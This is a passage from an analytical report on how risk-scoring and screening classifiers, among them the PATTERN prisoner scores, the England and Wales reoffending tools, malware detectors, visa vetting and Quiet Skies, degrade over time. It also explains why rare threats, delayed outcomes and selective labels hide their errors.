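A large limitation of these results is that everyone in the cohorts left prison before the Bureau began scoring prisoners with PATTERN, so the tests measure how a fixed formula's accuracy changes over time when nobody is reacting to it. Men can now take 3 points off their general score by completing one course, and 12 by completing eleven. If prisoners take courses for the points, completing a course may become a poorer predictor of who will stay out of trouble. *Revalidation of the first step act risk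 assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) also tested the tool, but it is not an independent check because Labrecque and Hester are the Institute's contractors for its annual reviews.

The pandemic also makes the latest cohort harder to interpret. General reoffending among men fell from 48.5% for 2018 releases to 46.8% for 2019 releases, whose three years of follow-up ran into 2021 and 2022. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024), a US policy organisation, compared people released in 2019 with others released later under the First Step Act. It warned that disruption to police, courts and prisons may explain some of the difference in reoffending. If police make fewer arrests, a tool will seem to overpredict even if people's behaviour has not changed. But recorded violence among men rose slightly between the 2018 and 2019 cohorts, so any such disruption did not affect all arrests equally.

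### Reoffending scores in England and Wales

PATTERN's reviewers followed one tool over several years. In *Revalidation*, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) instead tested many tools of different ages on the same group of people, who began community supervision in England and Wales between July and December 2018. They followed these people for two years, then allowed roughly two more for convictions and cautions to reach the police database. They rated each tool's calibration and discrimination separately.

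| Score, and the reoffending it predicts | Data behind it | Calibration in the 2018 group | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS3, any reoffending | January–March 2002 | Well calibrated | Good |
| OVP1, most non-sexual violence | 2002–2004 | Well calibrated | Acceptable |
| RSR SNSV, serious non-sexual violence | 2005–2008 | Well calibrated | Good |
| OSP/C, sexual offences involving contact | Up to March 2008 | Very large error | Acceptable |
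| OSP/I, indecent images of children | Up to March 2008 | Large error | Excellent |

The oldest score in the table was still well calibrated 16 years after the period its data came from, while two newer ones, both for sexual offending, had come to badly underpredict reoffending. The indecent-images score ranked people very well despite its large calibration error, so someone who checked only the ranking would have rated it the best in the table. The contact-offence score also ranked people less well than it had in earlier published research.

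In a companion study, the Ministry of Justice examined whether recent changes in offending patterns were the cause. Such changes could easily affect sexual offences while leaving overall reoffending much the same. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy unless we also know how quickly the behaviour it predicts is changing.

The Ministry also adds the two sexual offending scores to the serious violence score to produce a combined score, RSR. Craik and colleagues found only a small calibration error in RSR. This is probably because women, and men with no history of sexual offending, receive no separate sexual offending score, so the large errors affect a limited part of the caseload. An agency that checked only RSR could have missed the large errors.

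The good result for OGRS3 has limits too. Craik and colleagues judged its calibration on the average for everyone, which can hide overestimates for some groups and underestimates for others. Everyone in the main test had also just started supervision. The risk of reoffending falls as people spend more months in the community without a new offence, but OGRS3 does not account for this. If a probation officer still used the original score a year later for someone who had not reoffended, it would tend to be too high even if the model had not decayed.

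Developers used data from 2005 to 2008 to build replacements for OGRS3 and OVP1 that do account for time without an offence. The prison and probation service never introduced them because it lacked the resources. The violence tool and another predictor use the OGRS3 score as an input, according to Statewatch's *UK*, an article on the Ministry's scoring system, so if OGRS3 did decay, its errors could spread to other scores.

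### Hospitals and malware

A longer unbroken series comes from medicine. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the following nine years. All seven continued to rank patients well but increasingly overstated their risk, and this was closely linked to changes in how often kidney injury occurred. The overstatement grew in the regression models and stayed small in the machine-learning ones. As in Vela and colleagues' weather data, the choice of model affected the decay even though the population was the same.

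Unlike kidney patients, people who write malicious software have a strong incentive to fool the model. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) used about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, training malware detectors on the older apps and testing them on newer ones in date order. Earlier studies had reported F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and precision, of up to 0.99. The detectors did far worse in this test, and they lost accuracy within months.

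Part of that gap came from flawed tests rather than decay. Many earlier tests mixed apps from different dates, so a detector could train on malware newer than the apps it was tested on. Others used an unrealistically high share of malware, which inflates precision. A detector with a published score of 0.99 may have performed much worse on its first day of real use. To measure decay, an agency needs a baseline from a test that trains the model on older data and evaluates it on newer data, with a realistic base rate.

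### Comparing the rates

The studies use different measures, so there is no common rate of decay per year to calculate.

| Domain | Time span | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, hospital waits, flights and shares (Vela and colleagues) | Up to several years | Squared error | Grew in 91% of 128 pairs |
| Any reoffending, men leaving US federal prisons | 2014–2015 to 2019 releases | AUC of last score | 0.784 to 0.775 |
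| Violent reoffending, men leaving US federal prisons | 2014–2015 to 2019 releases | AUC of last score | 0.767 to 0.770 |
| Same men, "high" group only | 2014–2015 to 2019 releases | New arrests for violence | 35.0% to 38.7% |
| Any reoffending, England and Wales (Craik and colleagues) | 2002 data, 2018 test | Calibration and discrimination | Still well calibrated; discrimination good |
| Contact sexual reoffending, England and Wales (Craik and colleagues) | Data up to 2008, 2018 test | Calibration and discrimination | Very large underprediction; discrimination lower than in earlier research |
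| Kidney injury, US veterans' hospitals | 2003 to 2012 | Calibration and discrimination | Growing overprediction in regression models; discrimination held |
| Android malware | 2014 to 2016 | F1 | Substantial loss, beginning within months |

When the people or events being judged were not trying to defeat the model, models usually kept ranking cases well for longer than they stayed calibrated. The malware detectors lost their ability to tell the classes apart, which is harder to repair than lost calibration. Changing the model can degrade performance even faster, in a single step, as one of the language-model updates that Yu and colleagues tested did.

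None of these rates transfers directly to security screening. PATTERN's stability depends a good deal on youth and criminal history, which prisoners cannot change and which can contribute 75 of the 109 points on the men's general scale. Visa applicants can change much more of their file before applying again. But a malware author can test thousands of variants against a detector in an afternoon, while a visa applicant may wait months for one decision and never learn the reason. The malware studies may therefore overstate how fast applicants adapt, especially if the agency reveals little about its decisions.

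The reviewers also had far more outcomes to work with. Each cohort included thousands of reoffenders, so they could measure the AUC for men to within about 0.005. The fictional visa system receives 100 true threats a year, so the margin on a similar AUC would be roughly ten times wider, even if the agency learned about every threat. The agency could not distinguish a decline as small as PATTERN's, or even one several times larger, from random variation.

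## Why do mistakes about security risk take years to show?

Banks find out quickly when their card-fraud classifiers go wrong. If a bank approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder often reports it within days or weeks, and the report identifies the exact transaction. A large bank also receives many reports every day, so it soon notices a rise in missed fraud.

A visa office gets much worse feedback when it admits a dangerous person. Dangerous applicants are rare, so even twice as many mistakes would add few cases. The harm may come years after the decision, and until then the office has no outcome label, a gap researchers call label delay. The harm may also stay secret, or come to light without anyone tracing it back to the visa.

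### Rare threats

The National Research Council's polygraph report also compares two thresholds for screening 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, again with an optimistic assumption about the test's accuracy.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
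| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

Neither result is attractive. Investigators must either look for 8 spies among 1,606 suspects or leave 8 of the 10 spies in their jobs.

An agency would also learn about false alarms much sooner than about missed spies. Suppose it moves from the first threshold to the second. It will see almost immediately that failed tests have dropped from 1,606 to 41, which saves its investigators a great deal of work. Missed spies have risen from 2 to 8, but the agency learns this only as it catches them. If it has a 13% chance each year of catching any given missed spy, so that about half are caught within five years, the chance that it catches none in the first year is 76% with 2 missed spies and 33% with 8. A year without catching a missed spy is therefore only weak evidence that the agency chose the better threshold.

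Known failures of US immigration vetting are rarer still. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes tighter immigration limits, used court records, government releases and news reports to trace how terrorism offenders had entered the country. It attributed 13 entries between October 2001 and September 2016 to vetting failures, or one for every 29 million approvals. Most of those years had no failures, and almost three-quarters of the 13 people entered between 2007 and 2009. An official who counted failures at the end of 2009 would have missed some of that cluster, including two Iraqi insurgents whom the government had admitted as refugees that year and the FBI did not arrest until 2011.

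### From entry to offence

In Cato's cases, the offence came an average of about two and a half years after entry. *Learning from Our Mistakes* (Bensman, 2023) reports longer times from entry to discovery, using a database at the Center for Immigration Studies, which wants stricter vetting: five years in 36 terrorism-related cases, three years and five months in espionage cases, and 19 years in four human rights cases. Bensman does not say whether these figures are means or medians, and warns that the cases are not representative, because the Center chose them largely for having enough public information to analyse.

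Part of the difference comes from measuring the delay until discovery instead of until the offence. Cato's average is also likely to be too short, because its method excludes long delays. It counted offences only up to October 2017, so someone who entered in 2015 could be included only if the delay was about two years or less. It also assumed that anyone charged more than ten years after entry had become an extremist in the United States, so it left those cases out.

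These cut-offs could make the average delay look much shorter than it is. Suppose that missed entrants arrived evenly over Cato's 15 years, that each had a constant chance of offending, and that the true average delay was about seven years. A study with the same cut-offs would report an average of about 3.3 years. Cato allows for late cases by estimating that about two more failures had yet to surface, based on one arrest every 15 months and a delay of two and a half years. That estimate uses the shortened average, so the real number may be higher.

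In any count of this kind, the same problem makes recent screening look better than it is, because people admitted last year have had less time to offend than people admitted ten years ago.

### People who became dangerous later

No border check can find an intention that does not yet exist, so admitting someone who becomes dangerous later is not a screening error. Sayfullo Saipov won a US green card in the visa lottery in 2010 and killed eight people with a truck in 2017. Investigators concluded that he had radicalised online after he arrived. Admitting Waad Alwan, one of the two Iraqi insurgents, was a screening error. After he was admitted, the FBI found his fingerprints on the detonator of a bomb used against Americans in Iraq, and it later built a fingerprint database that Cato says would have kept him out.

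Most foreign-born extremists in the United States, like Saipov, seem to have radicalised after they arrived. A draft Department of Homeland Security assessment, leaked in 2017, examined 88 foreign-born people who had taken part in terrorism-related activity since 2011. Half had come as children, and most had lived in the country for at least ten years before their indictment or death. The department judged that most had probably radicalised several years after entry, "limiting the ability of screening and vetting officials to prevent their entry", as quoted in New America's *Five Problems with the DHS/DOJ Report on Foreign Terrorist Entry*. The delay therefore mostly reflects how long people took to become dangerous. An agency that treated all 88 as screening errors would overstate both the number of its mistakes and the time they took to appear.

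Separating people who radicalised before entry from those who radicalised afterwards takes judgement, and with so few cases each judgement matters. The Cato Institute found 25 people who entered after the September 2001 attacks, aged 16 or over, and committed a terrorism offence within ten years. It found evidence that 12 had radicalised after arrival and counted the other 13 as failures. In a separate count of adults, Cato found that the government had established earlier radicalisation in 11 cases and that six more were uncertain, so the number of failures could be from 11 to 17. In January 2018 the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice reported that they had no unclassified statistics on when offenders had radicalised.

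### How long spies go undetected

Spies can operate for much longer. Herbig's study for the US Defense Department, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offences. She grouped them by when they began and recorded how long they spied.

| Began spying | People | Intercepted before passing anything | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
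|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

The drop from 37% to 26% in the last column, which Herbig calls heartening for counterespionage, came from a rise in interceptions. In the 1980s, young military volunteers tried to sell secrets and usually failed. Among people who did pass information, the share who lasted five years or more was 40% in the first group and 42% in the second.

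That share fell to 25% in the latest group, but the data for this group have the same weakness as Cato's. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and anyone who began in the 1990s and remained undetected is missing from the table. Better detection may explain some of the fall, but the table cannot show how much.

The length of a spy's career can also understate how long detection took, because some spies stop years before anyone finds out. Herbig notes that several older spies came to light only after her department's previous report in 2008. John Walker, a navy radioman, had been betraying secrets for 20 years when he was caught in 1985.

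Not every spy was a vetting mistake, either. In the latest group, 44% held no current security clearance when they began spying, and some of the others may have been loyal when the government cleared them. Agencies can address later changes by checking cleared staff repeatedly. By March 2021, about three-quarters of the eligible US national security workforce was enrolled in automated record checks, according to *Personnel Vetting* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. But the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had not assessed how well those checks performed.

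### Harm that nobody traces back to the decision

Some missed threats never receive a usable outcome label. Herbig has no doubt that some spies have never been found, and governments have reasons to keep quiet about some of those they do find. Prosecutors often accept a plea to a lesser charge, which can be as minor as storing documents improperly, to avoid discussing classified information in open court. Other suspects have retired, received immunity or gone abroad in an exchange. Herbig included such people when public evidence of espionage was clear, but an agency that searched only for espionage convictions would record them as harmless.

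Terrorism records are ambiguous in a similar way. Cato found that 45% of the 627 people on the Justice Department's list of terrorism-related convictions had gone to prison solely for other offences, such as making false statements or visa fraud. Cato left out people with no terrorism offence, while Bensman classifies cases mainly by how the authorities first investigated them. A man investigated for terrorism but convicted only of lying on a visa form could therefore count as a terrorism vetting failure in Bensman's database and be absent from Cato's.

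Even a famous attack can be hard to trace to one decision. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up a flight to the United States on Christmas Day 2009. Consular officers had refused him a visa twice in 2004, but a supervisor reversed the second refusal. In 2008 he received another visa, visited Houston and left without incident. His father warned a US embassy about him in late 2009, and the State Department sought to revoke the visa, but an intelligence agency that wanted to keep watching him asked the department not to. Cato counts the case as a vetting failure but calls that classification debatable. An analyst using the case to test a visa classifier would have to decide whether to label the 2004 application, the 2008 application or neither as a "threat".

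### How long could a doubling of missed threats go unnoticed?

The fictional visa system from earlier illustrates the combined effect of rarity and delay. As before, its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, so it misses 40 of its 100 true threats a year instead of 20. The agency tracks only the total number of missed threats that come to light.

The calculation assumes that every missed threat eventually surfaces, that each has the same chance of surfacing in any year, and that half surface within five years. The rate of surfacing, λ, is then ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139 a year, and the average delay is 1/λ, or 7.2 years. The calculation also assumes that, before the decline, the system had run unchanged long enough to reach a steady state, in which it missed 20 new threats each year while 20 old ones surfaced. At any time in that state, about 144 missed threats (20 × 7.2) were in the country undetected.

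After the decline, the number of extra cases that have surfaced by year t is:

extra surfaced = 20 × [t − (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ]

| Years since the decline | Surfaced cases expected without it | Extra surfaced cases | Extra threats admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 11 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 28 | 100 |

After one year, the agency would expect to know of 21 cases instead of 20. Nobody would notice the difference, because a count that averages 20 varies by four or five from year to year by chance.

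Suppose the agency raises an alarm when the total is so high that chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. For counts of this size, that means an excess of about 1.645 times the square root of the expected total. After three years, the alarm requires an excess of about 13, but the average excess is only 11. The average excess reaches the alarm threshold after about 3.4 years. By then the system has admitted 68 extra threats, of whom about 14 have surfaced, and the agency has only about an even chance of having seen enough cases to raise the alarm.

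With 10 true threats a year instead of 100, the same fall in sensitivity would raise misses from 2 to 4 a year, and the average excess would take over eight years to reach the alarm level. Such waits are long partly because threats are rare and partly because missed threats don't all surface immediately. If they did, the alarm would take about two months with 100 threats a year and more than a year with 10.

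The alarm comes later when missed threats stay secret. If only half of the missed threats in the larger system ever surfaced, the alarm would come after about 4.4 years instead of 3.4. If one in ten surfaced, it would come after over eight years, because the agency would see as few cases as it does with the smaller system. The larger system would have admitted about 165 extra threats by then.

An agency can do better if it knows when each person entered and already suspects a particular date, such as the day it introduced a new form. It can then ignore older mistakes and compare the number of people admitted since that date who have surfaced with the number who normally would have by then. On the same assumptions, the agency would detect the doubling in a little under two years. But it would be relying on about seven cases when it expected three or four, so a few extra arrests after a police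 campaign could cause a false alarm.

All these estimates are optimistic because they assume the agency knows the normal rate of surfacing exactly. They also assume a constant chance of surfacing, which may be wrong. If most people wait at least two years before they act, almost no evidence will arrive in the first two years. And an alarm would not show that the classifier had become worse, because doubling the base rate would have the same effect.

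### What can an agency conclude from no events?

Many security agencies have no known failures to count. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much such a record proves, called the rule of three. If an event has probability p in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies:

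(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 1,000 cases without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 1,000.

The rule assumes that any event would already have come to light. If half of all missed threats take more than five years to surface, only about 7% of the threats admitted during a year will have surfaced by the end of that year. A clean record for a million people admitted during the year therefore provides about as much evidence as a clean record for 66,000 people whose outcomes are fully known, so the upper bound is about 15 times as high as the rule gives.

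Cato's study includes a clean record of this kind. Over the study's 30 years, nationals of the eight countries covered by President Trump's travel bans received 348,740 immigrant visas, and none of them became a vetting failure. By the rule of three, their true failure rate could still have been as high as 1 in 116,000, at least eleven times the average Cato found for immigrant visas (1 in 1.3 million before the September 2001 attacks and 1 in 3.4 million after). The record does not support the claim that these applicants were unusually dangerous, but it covers too few visas to rule that out.

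### Quiet Skies

Quiet Skies was a US programme that selected air passengers for extra attention even though they were not on a terrorist watchlist. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) started it in 2012, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*. At first, selected passengers went through more thorough screening at the airport. From 2018, air marshals also followed selected passengers through airports and onto flights, noting behaviour such as fidgeting, sweating or staring (Los Angeles Times, 2020). The programme selected people using written rules rather than a model learned from data, but assessing its accuracy would require the same outcome data as assessing a learned model.

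The DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) found that TSA had set no goals or measures that could demonstrate the effectiveness of its Quiet Skies programme, and that it had not always followed its own guidance. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the programme in June 2025. Her department said it had cost $200 million a year and "failed to stop a single terrorist attack", according to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*.

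That record is weak evidence about whether the rules worked. The only available count comes from a hostile Techdirt article, *TSA Oversight Says Agency's Suspicionless Surveillance Program Is Worthless*, which reports that marshals followed about 5,000 people and stopped no terrorists. If that count is accurate, it rules out a high success rate, since the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. If 0.8% of the programme's flags had been right, as in the fictional visa system, marshals would have followed about 40 terrorists.

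Finding no terrorists among 5,000 selected passengers does not rule out a rate that would be impressive for such a rare threat. Suppose that one passenger in 29 million is a terrorist, using Cato's figure for visa approvals as a rough guide, and that the rules made a selected passenger 1,000 times more likely than average to be one. The chance of finding no terrorists among the 5,000 would still be 84%. If the rules were worthless, it would be almost 100%. Finding none is therefore likely in either case. To exclude rules that good with 95% confidence, marshals would have had to follow about 87,000 people without finding a terrorist.

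Years without an attack on an airliner would not prove that Quiet Skies succeeded, because most years before it began had no such attack. The programme might have deterred someone, but a person who gives up a plan leaves no record of doing so. A terrorist who was only travelling might also have done nothing on the flight that a marshal would note down.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Council on American-Islamic Relations also objected that the programme might be singling out law-abiding travellers by race or religion, which TSA denied. Noem said that the Biden administration had used it against political opponents, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that TSA had put Tulsi Gabbard, later the director of national intelligence, on the list after she criticised the president and vice-president. The senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee called the accusation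 of political use a lie (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025). If officials did add people for political reasons, we could learn even less about the rules from the lack of results, because the rules had not selected those people.

In TSA's favour, its aim was reasonable. Watchlists cannot include attackers nobody has identified, and extra screening might find a weapon on such an attacker. Even Senator Chuck Grassley, who welcomed the programme's closure, described it as well-intended when it was set up (Grassley, in *Transportation Security Administration*). The agency also accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations for measuring and overseeing the programme.

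Quiet Skies was expensive and put thousands of people under surveillance, and eight years after it began, TSA had still not decided what result would count as evidence that it worked. These were the reasons for closing it, and they did not depend on how many attacks it had stopped. TSA could have tested part of the system by sending through staff who posed as threats, without waiting for a real terrorist to board a plane.

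## How does the decision itself hide the classifier's errors?

When a visa office mistakenly admits a dangerous person, the mistake may come to light years later. But the office will almost never find out that it refused a harmless person, because the applicant stays at home and nobody learns what they would have done in the country. Outcome labels therefore exist only for cases decided one way, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

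### Which errors an agency can see

As before, X is an applicant's file, and Y is 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless person. Let D be 1 if the agency admits the applicant and 0 if it refuses. The agency knows X and D for everyone, but it can learn Y only when D = 1. It can therefore use its records to estimate only P(Y | X, D = 1), the risk among admitted applicants with a given kind of file. To decide on new applicants, it needs P(Y | X), the risk among all applicants with that kind of file.

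De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on such records estimates risk among the people an official judged safe, rather than among everyone the official assessed. Suppose consular officers interview applicants who have no local sponsor and refuse those whose accounts prove inconsistent. The ones they admit will be safer on average than all applicants without a sponsor, so a model trained on the files, without the interviews, will underestimate the risk such applicants pose.

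The fictional system that screens a million applicants a year shows how much is missing. Suppose that the agency refuses everyone the system flags.

| | Would be a threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Unknown | Unknown | 10,079 |
| Admitted | 20, if all come to light | 989,901, by subtraction | 989,921 |

The agency knows how many people it refused but not how many of them were threats. Sensitivity, the false-positive rate and precision all depend on that number, so the agency cannot calculate any of them. The only error rate it can measure is the share of admitted people who turn out to be threats.

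Selective searches and audits hide the cases a classifier misses. A tax office learns whether the returns it audits are fraudulent, so it soon discovers false alarms, but it never learns of fraud in the returns it doesn't audit.

In visa and detention decisions, the visible errors all come from leniency. A minister may have to answer for an attack by someone officers admitted, but nobody can name the refused applicants who would have been harmless. An office that refused everybody would have no known errors. Some refused applicants appeal or apply again, which gives the office a few clues. But a successful appeal usually shows that the refusal broke the rules, not that the applicant is harmless.

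### A fall in accuracy that the records miss

Suppose a smaller office receives 10,000 applicants a year, of whom 290 are threats, and refuses everyone its classifier flags. In year 2 a large foreign bank changes the layout of its statements, and the classifier starts to misclassify them as forgeries. It now flags 2,000 of the bank's customers whom it would previously have cleared. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the office eventually learns the outcome for everyone it admits.

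| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats refused (unknown to the office) | 200 | 220 |
| Harmless people refused (unknown to the office) | 800 | 2,780 |
| Threats admitted | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless people admitted | 8,910 | 6,930 |
| Accuracy on admitted cases | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy over all applicants | 91.1% | 71.5% |

Accuracy on the cases the office can check stays at 99.0%, while accuracy over all applicants falls by almost 20 percentage points. The number of wrongly refused people more than triples, but none of them has an outcome label.

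Managers would notice that refusals had risen from 1,000 to 3,000, but a real wave of forgery would have the same effect, so they might praise the classifier's developers for catching one. The outcome data are consistent with all 3,000 refused people being threats or all being harmless, so overall accuracy in year 2 could be anything from 69.3% to 99.3%. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) describes the same uncertainty about patients whom doctors never test for a disease.

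They narrow the range by using outside knowledge, such as how common the disease is in the whole population. If the visa office knew that 290 of its applicants were threats, it could subtract the 70 it admitted and conclude that it had refused 220. Cancer registries can supply such a figure, but security agencies rarely have one.

### Lenient and strict judges

Sometimes disagreement between officials supplies part of the missing evidence. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 758,000 defendants in New York City whom judges had released or detained before trial. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, and wanted to know if it could choose whom to detain better than the judges. This was hard to tell because nobody knew whether the detained defendants would have appeared in court if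 released.

Some judges release many more defendants than others. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used this variation in a method they called contraction, which they set out in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017):

1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. Their outcomes are known.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest, as if the model had detained them, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
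4. Count the failures among those who remain, and compare the total with the stricter judge's.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 miss their court dates. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 144 miss theirs. The model then removes the 100 defendants it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 900. If 50 of those 100 had missed court, 130 failures remain among 800 releases. The model has therefore done better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the comparison uses only the outcomes of defendants who were released.

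Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a wider policy in which the algorithm ranked all defendants. This policy could reduce crime (failure to appear, in their main measure) by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are less reliable than a contraction result because the researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done from the behaviour of similar defendants who were released.

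Contraction depends on the judges having similar cases. If the lenient judge sits in a court that mostly hears minor charges, a low failure rate may be due to the defendants rather than the judge's decisions. Courts that assign cases more or less at random meet this condition, but visa offices often do not. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) reports that the UK's decision centres each handle applications from different parts of the world, and that complex applications go to more senior officers. A strict centre and a lenient one may therefore be judging very different applicants.

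Contraction also requires the lenient judge to have released most defendants. It can show what would happen if a model detained more people than that judge did, but not what would happen if the model released someone the judge had detained. It tests the judge and the model together, not a model that replaces all judges.

Contraction has a more basic problem when an agency automates its decisions, because it needs some officers to be more lenient than others. If every officer must refuse anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, there is no lenient officer whose cases can be compared.

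D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with improving on the rules of thumb that evaluators now use for this problem and with demonstrating their methods in a criminal justice setting.

### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to under-represented kinds of case. If an office admits a quarter of the applicants with a certain kind of file, an analyst can count each of those it admits four times. This is called inverse probability weighting because the weight is one divided by the probability of being in the sample.

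The correction works only if every kind of case has some chance of being admitted, a condition statisticians call positivity. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the cases officials feel surest about never receive an outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If none of them are ever released, the correction has no one to weight more heavily. A model can still score these people, but only by extrapolating from defendants who may be quite different.

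Classifiers with a threshold create the same difficulty for a much larger group. They admit everyone below the threshold and refuse everyone above it, so each person's probability of admission is either one or zero. Chang and Wiens (2024) warn in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that threshold-based decisions leave such holes in training data and make weighting methods unstable.

Reweighting also requires that officials acted only on information in the records. Suppose they refused some applicants for seeming nervous in an interview, and nobody recorded this. The admitted applicants will then differ from refused ones with identical files, and counting each admitted applicant four times carries that difference into the estimate.

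De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest training the model to treat officials' judgement as the outcome for kinds of case they almost always decide the same way, and using observed outcomes where they disagree. They tried this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which referrals to investigate. It made little difference to the measured performance of a model trained on the real data, partly because there were few referrals that workers were almost certain to dismiss.

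The researchers then altered the data so that workers had confidently and correctly dismissed many more referrals. A model trained only on investigated cases gave some of the dismissed referrals high risk scores. Testing it only on investigated cases did not reveal these errors.

This remedy assumes that experts are right when they agree, but they may share a mistake. If an agency tells all its officers to distrust a nationality, they may consistently refuse people of that nationality, and the method would count those refusals as correct.

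### Late labels and withheld labels

Label delay and selective labels both leave gaps in an agency's data, but they distort its accuracy figures differently. Prati and de Faria treat a label as available only if enough time has passed for it to arrive and somebody sought it. If the delay is unrelated to both the model's decision and the true outcome, the visible labels give an outdated but otherwise fair picture. But if the model's decisions determine which labels exist, waiting does not correct the distortion.

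Researchers simulated 2,000 credit decisions at a time and compared the sensitivity an evaluator would measure with the true sensitivity. When labels were withheld, the evaluator saw outcomes for all approved applicants but for only a random 10% of rejected applicants.

| Labels available to the evaluator | Average error in measured sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All, after a short delay | +0.7 percentage points |
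| All for approved applicants, 10% for rejected ones | −43.1 percentage points |
| The same, after a short delay | −43.1 percentage points |

Measured sensitivity was too low because most of the bad risks the model caught were rejected applicants, whose labels were missing. The bad risks it missed had been approved, so they were all counted.

Prati and de Faria found errors of similar size when they withheld labels in the same way from a dataset of 284,807 real card transactions. Measured sensitivity, the share of fraud the model caught, was again more than 40 percentage points too low. The measured false-positive rate was also about 22 points too low, because the count left out most of the legitimate payments that the model had wrongly flagged.

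Replacing the missing labels with the model's own raw scores made its F1, which combines sensitivity and precision, appear to be 0.95 when it was actually 0.01. The model had flagged every case with a missing label, so its scores agreed with its decisions. Adjusting the scores to match known outcomes worked far better, but that adjustment relied on the random 10% of rejected cases.

The reassuring result for delay may not hold for security agencies. In the simulation, labels arrived after about 25 further decisions, and the monitor used data from about 100, so most of that data was complete. A security agency may wait longer for an outcome than the entire period its monitor covers. Delay can also depend on the outcome, since a terrorist may take years to surface and a harmless visitor never does anything that would confirm they were harmless. In one simulated run where frauds took 60 steps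 to confirm and legitimate cases took 5, measured sensitivity was 86% when true sensitivity was 71%. In the credit simulation, a similar difference in timing caused almost no error, so the effect is hard to predict.

### The UK visa streaming tool

An agency that lacks data on the outcome it wants to measure may use a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for it. A visa refusal is an official's decision, which may have been wrong. Refusals are still a tempting proxy for visa risk because every office has them, they are available immediately and they seem to identify bad applications.

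The UK Home Office introduced a "streaming tool" in 2015 that rated visa applications green, amber or red for risk. Nationality was an input, and applicants from countries on a "suspect" list automatically received a red rating, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). Officers were supposed to examine red applications more closely, and had to justify any approval to a more senior colleague. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

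A nationality could be added to the list if it was associated with many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying and working without permission. A red rating could therefore lead to more refusals, and those refusals could help keep the nationality on the list, which would produce more red ratings.

A simple calculation shows how strong this loop could be. Suppose 5% of visitors from each of two countries, A and B, overstay. Country A is on the list and its applicants succeed at the red rate, while applicants from B succeed at the green rate.

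| Per 100 applications | Country A (red) | Country B (green) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 51.4 | 0.5 |
| Admitted and overstayed | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Total adverse events | 53.8 | 5.5 |
| Overstayers per 100 people admitted | 5 | 5 |

Visitors from the two countries behave identically, but country A has almost ten times as many adverse events. Even if every visitor from country A left on time, the country would still have more than 51 adverse events per 100 applications. This example is extreme because it attributes the whole difference in refusals to the ratings. In practice, some refusals would be based on real evidence, such as a forged bank statement, and would carry useful information about risk.

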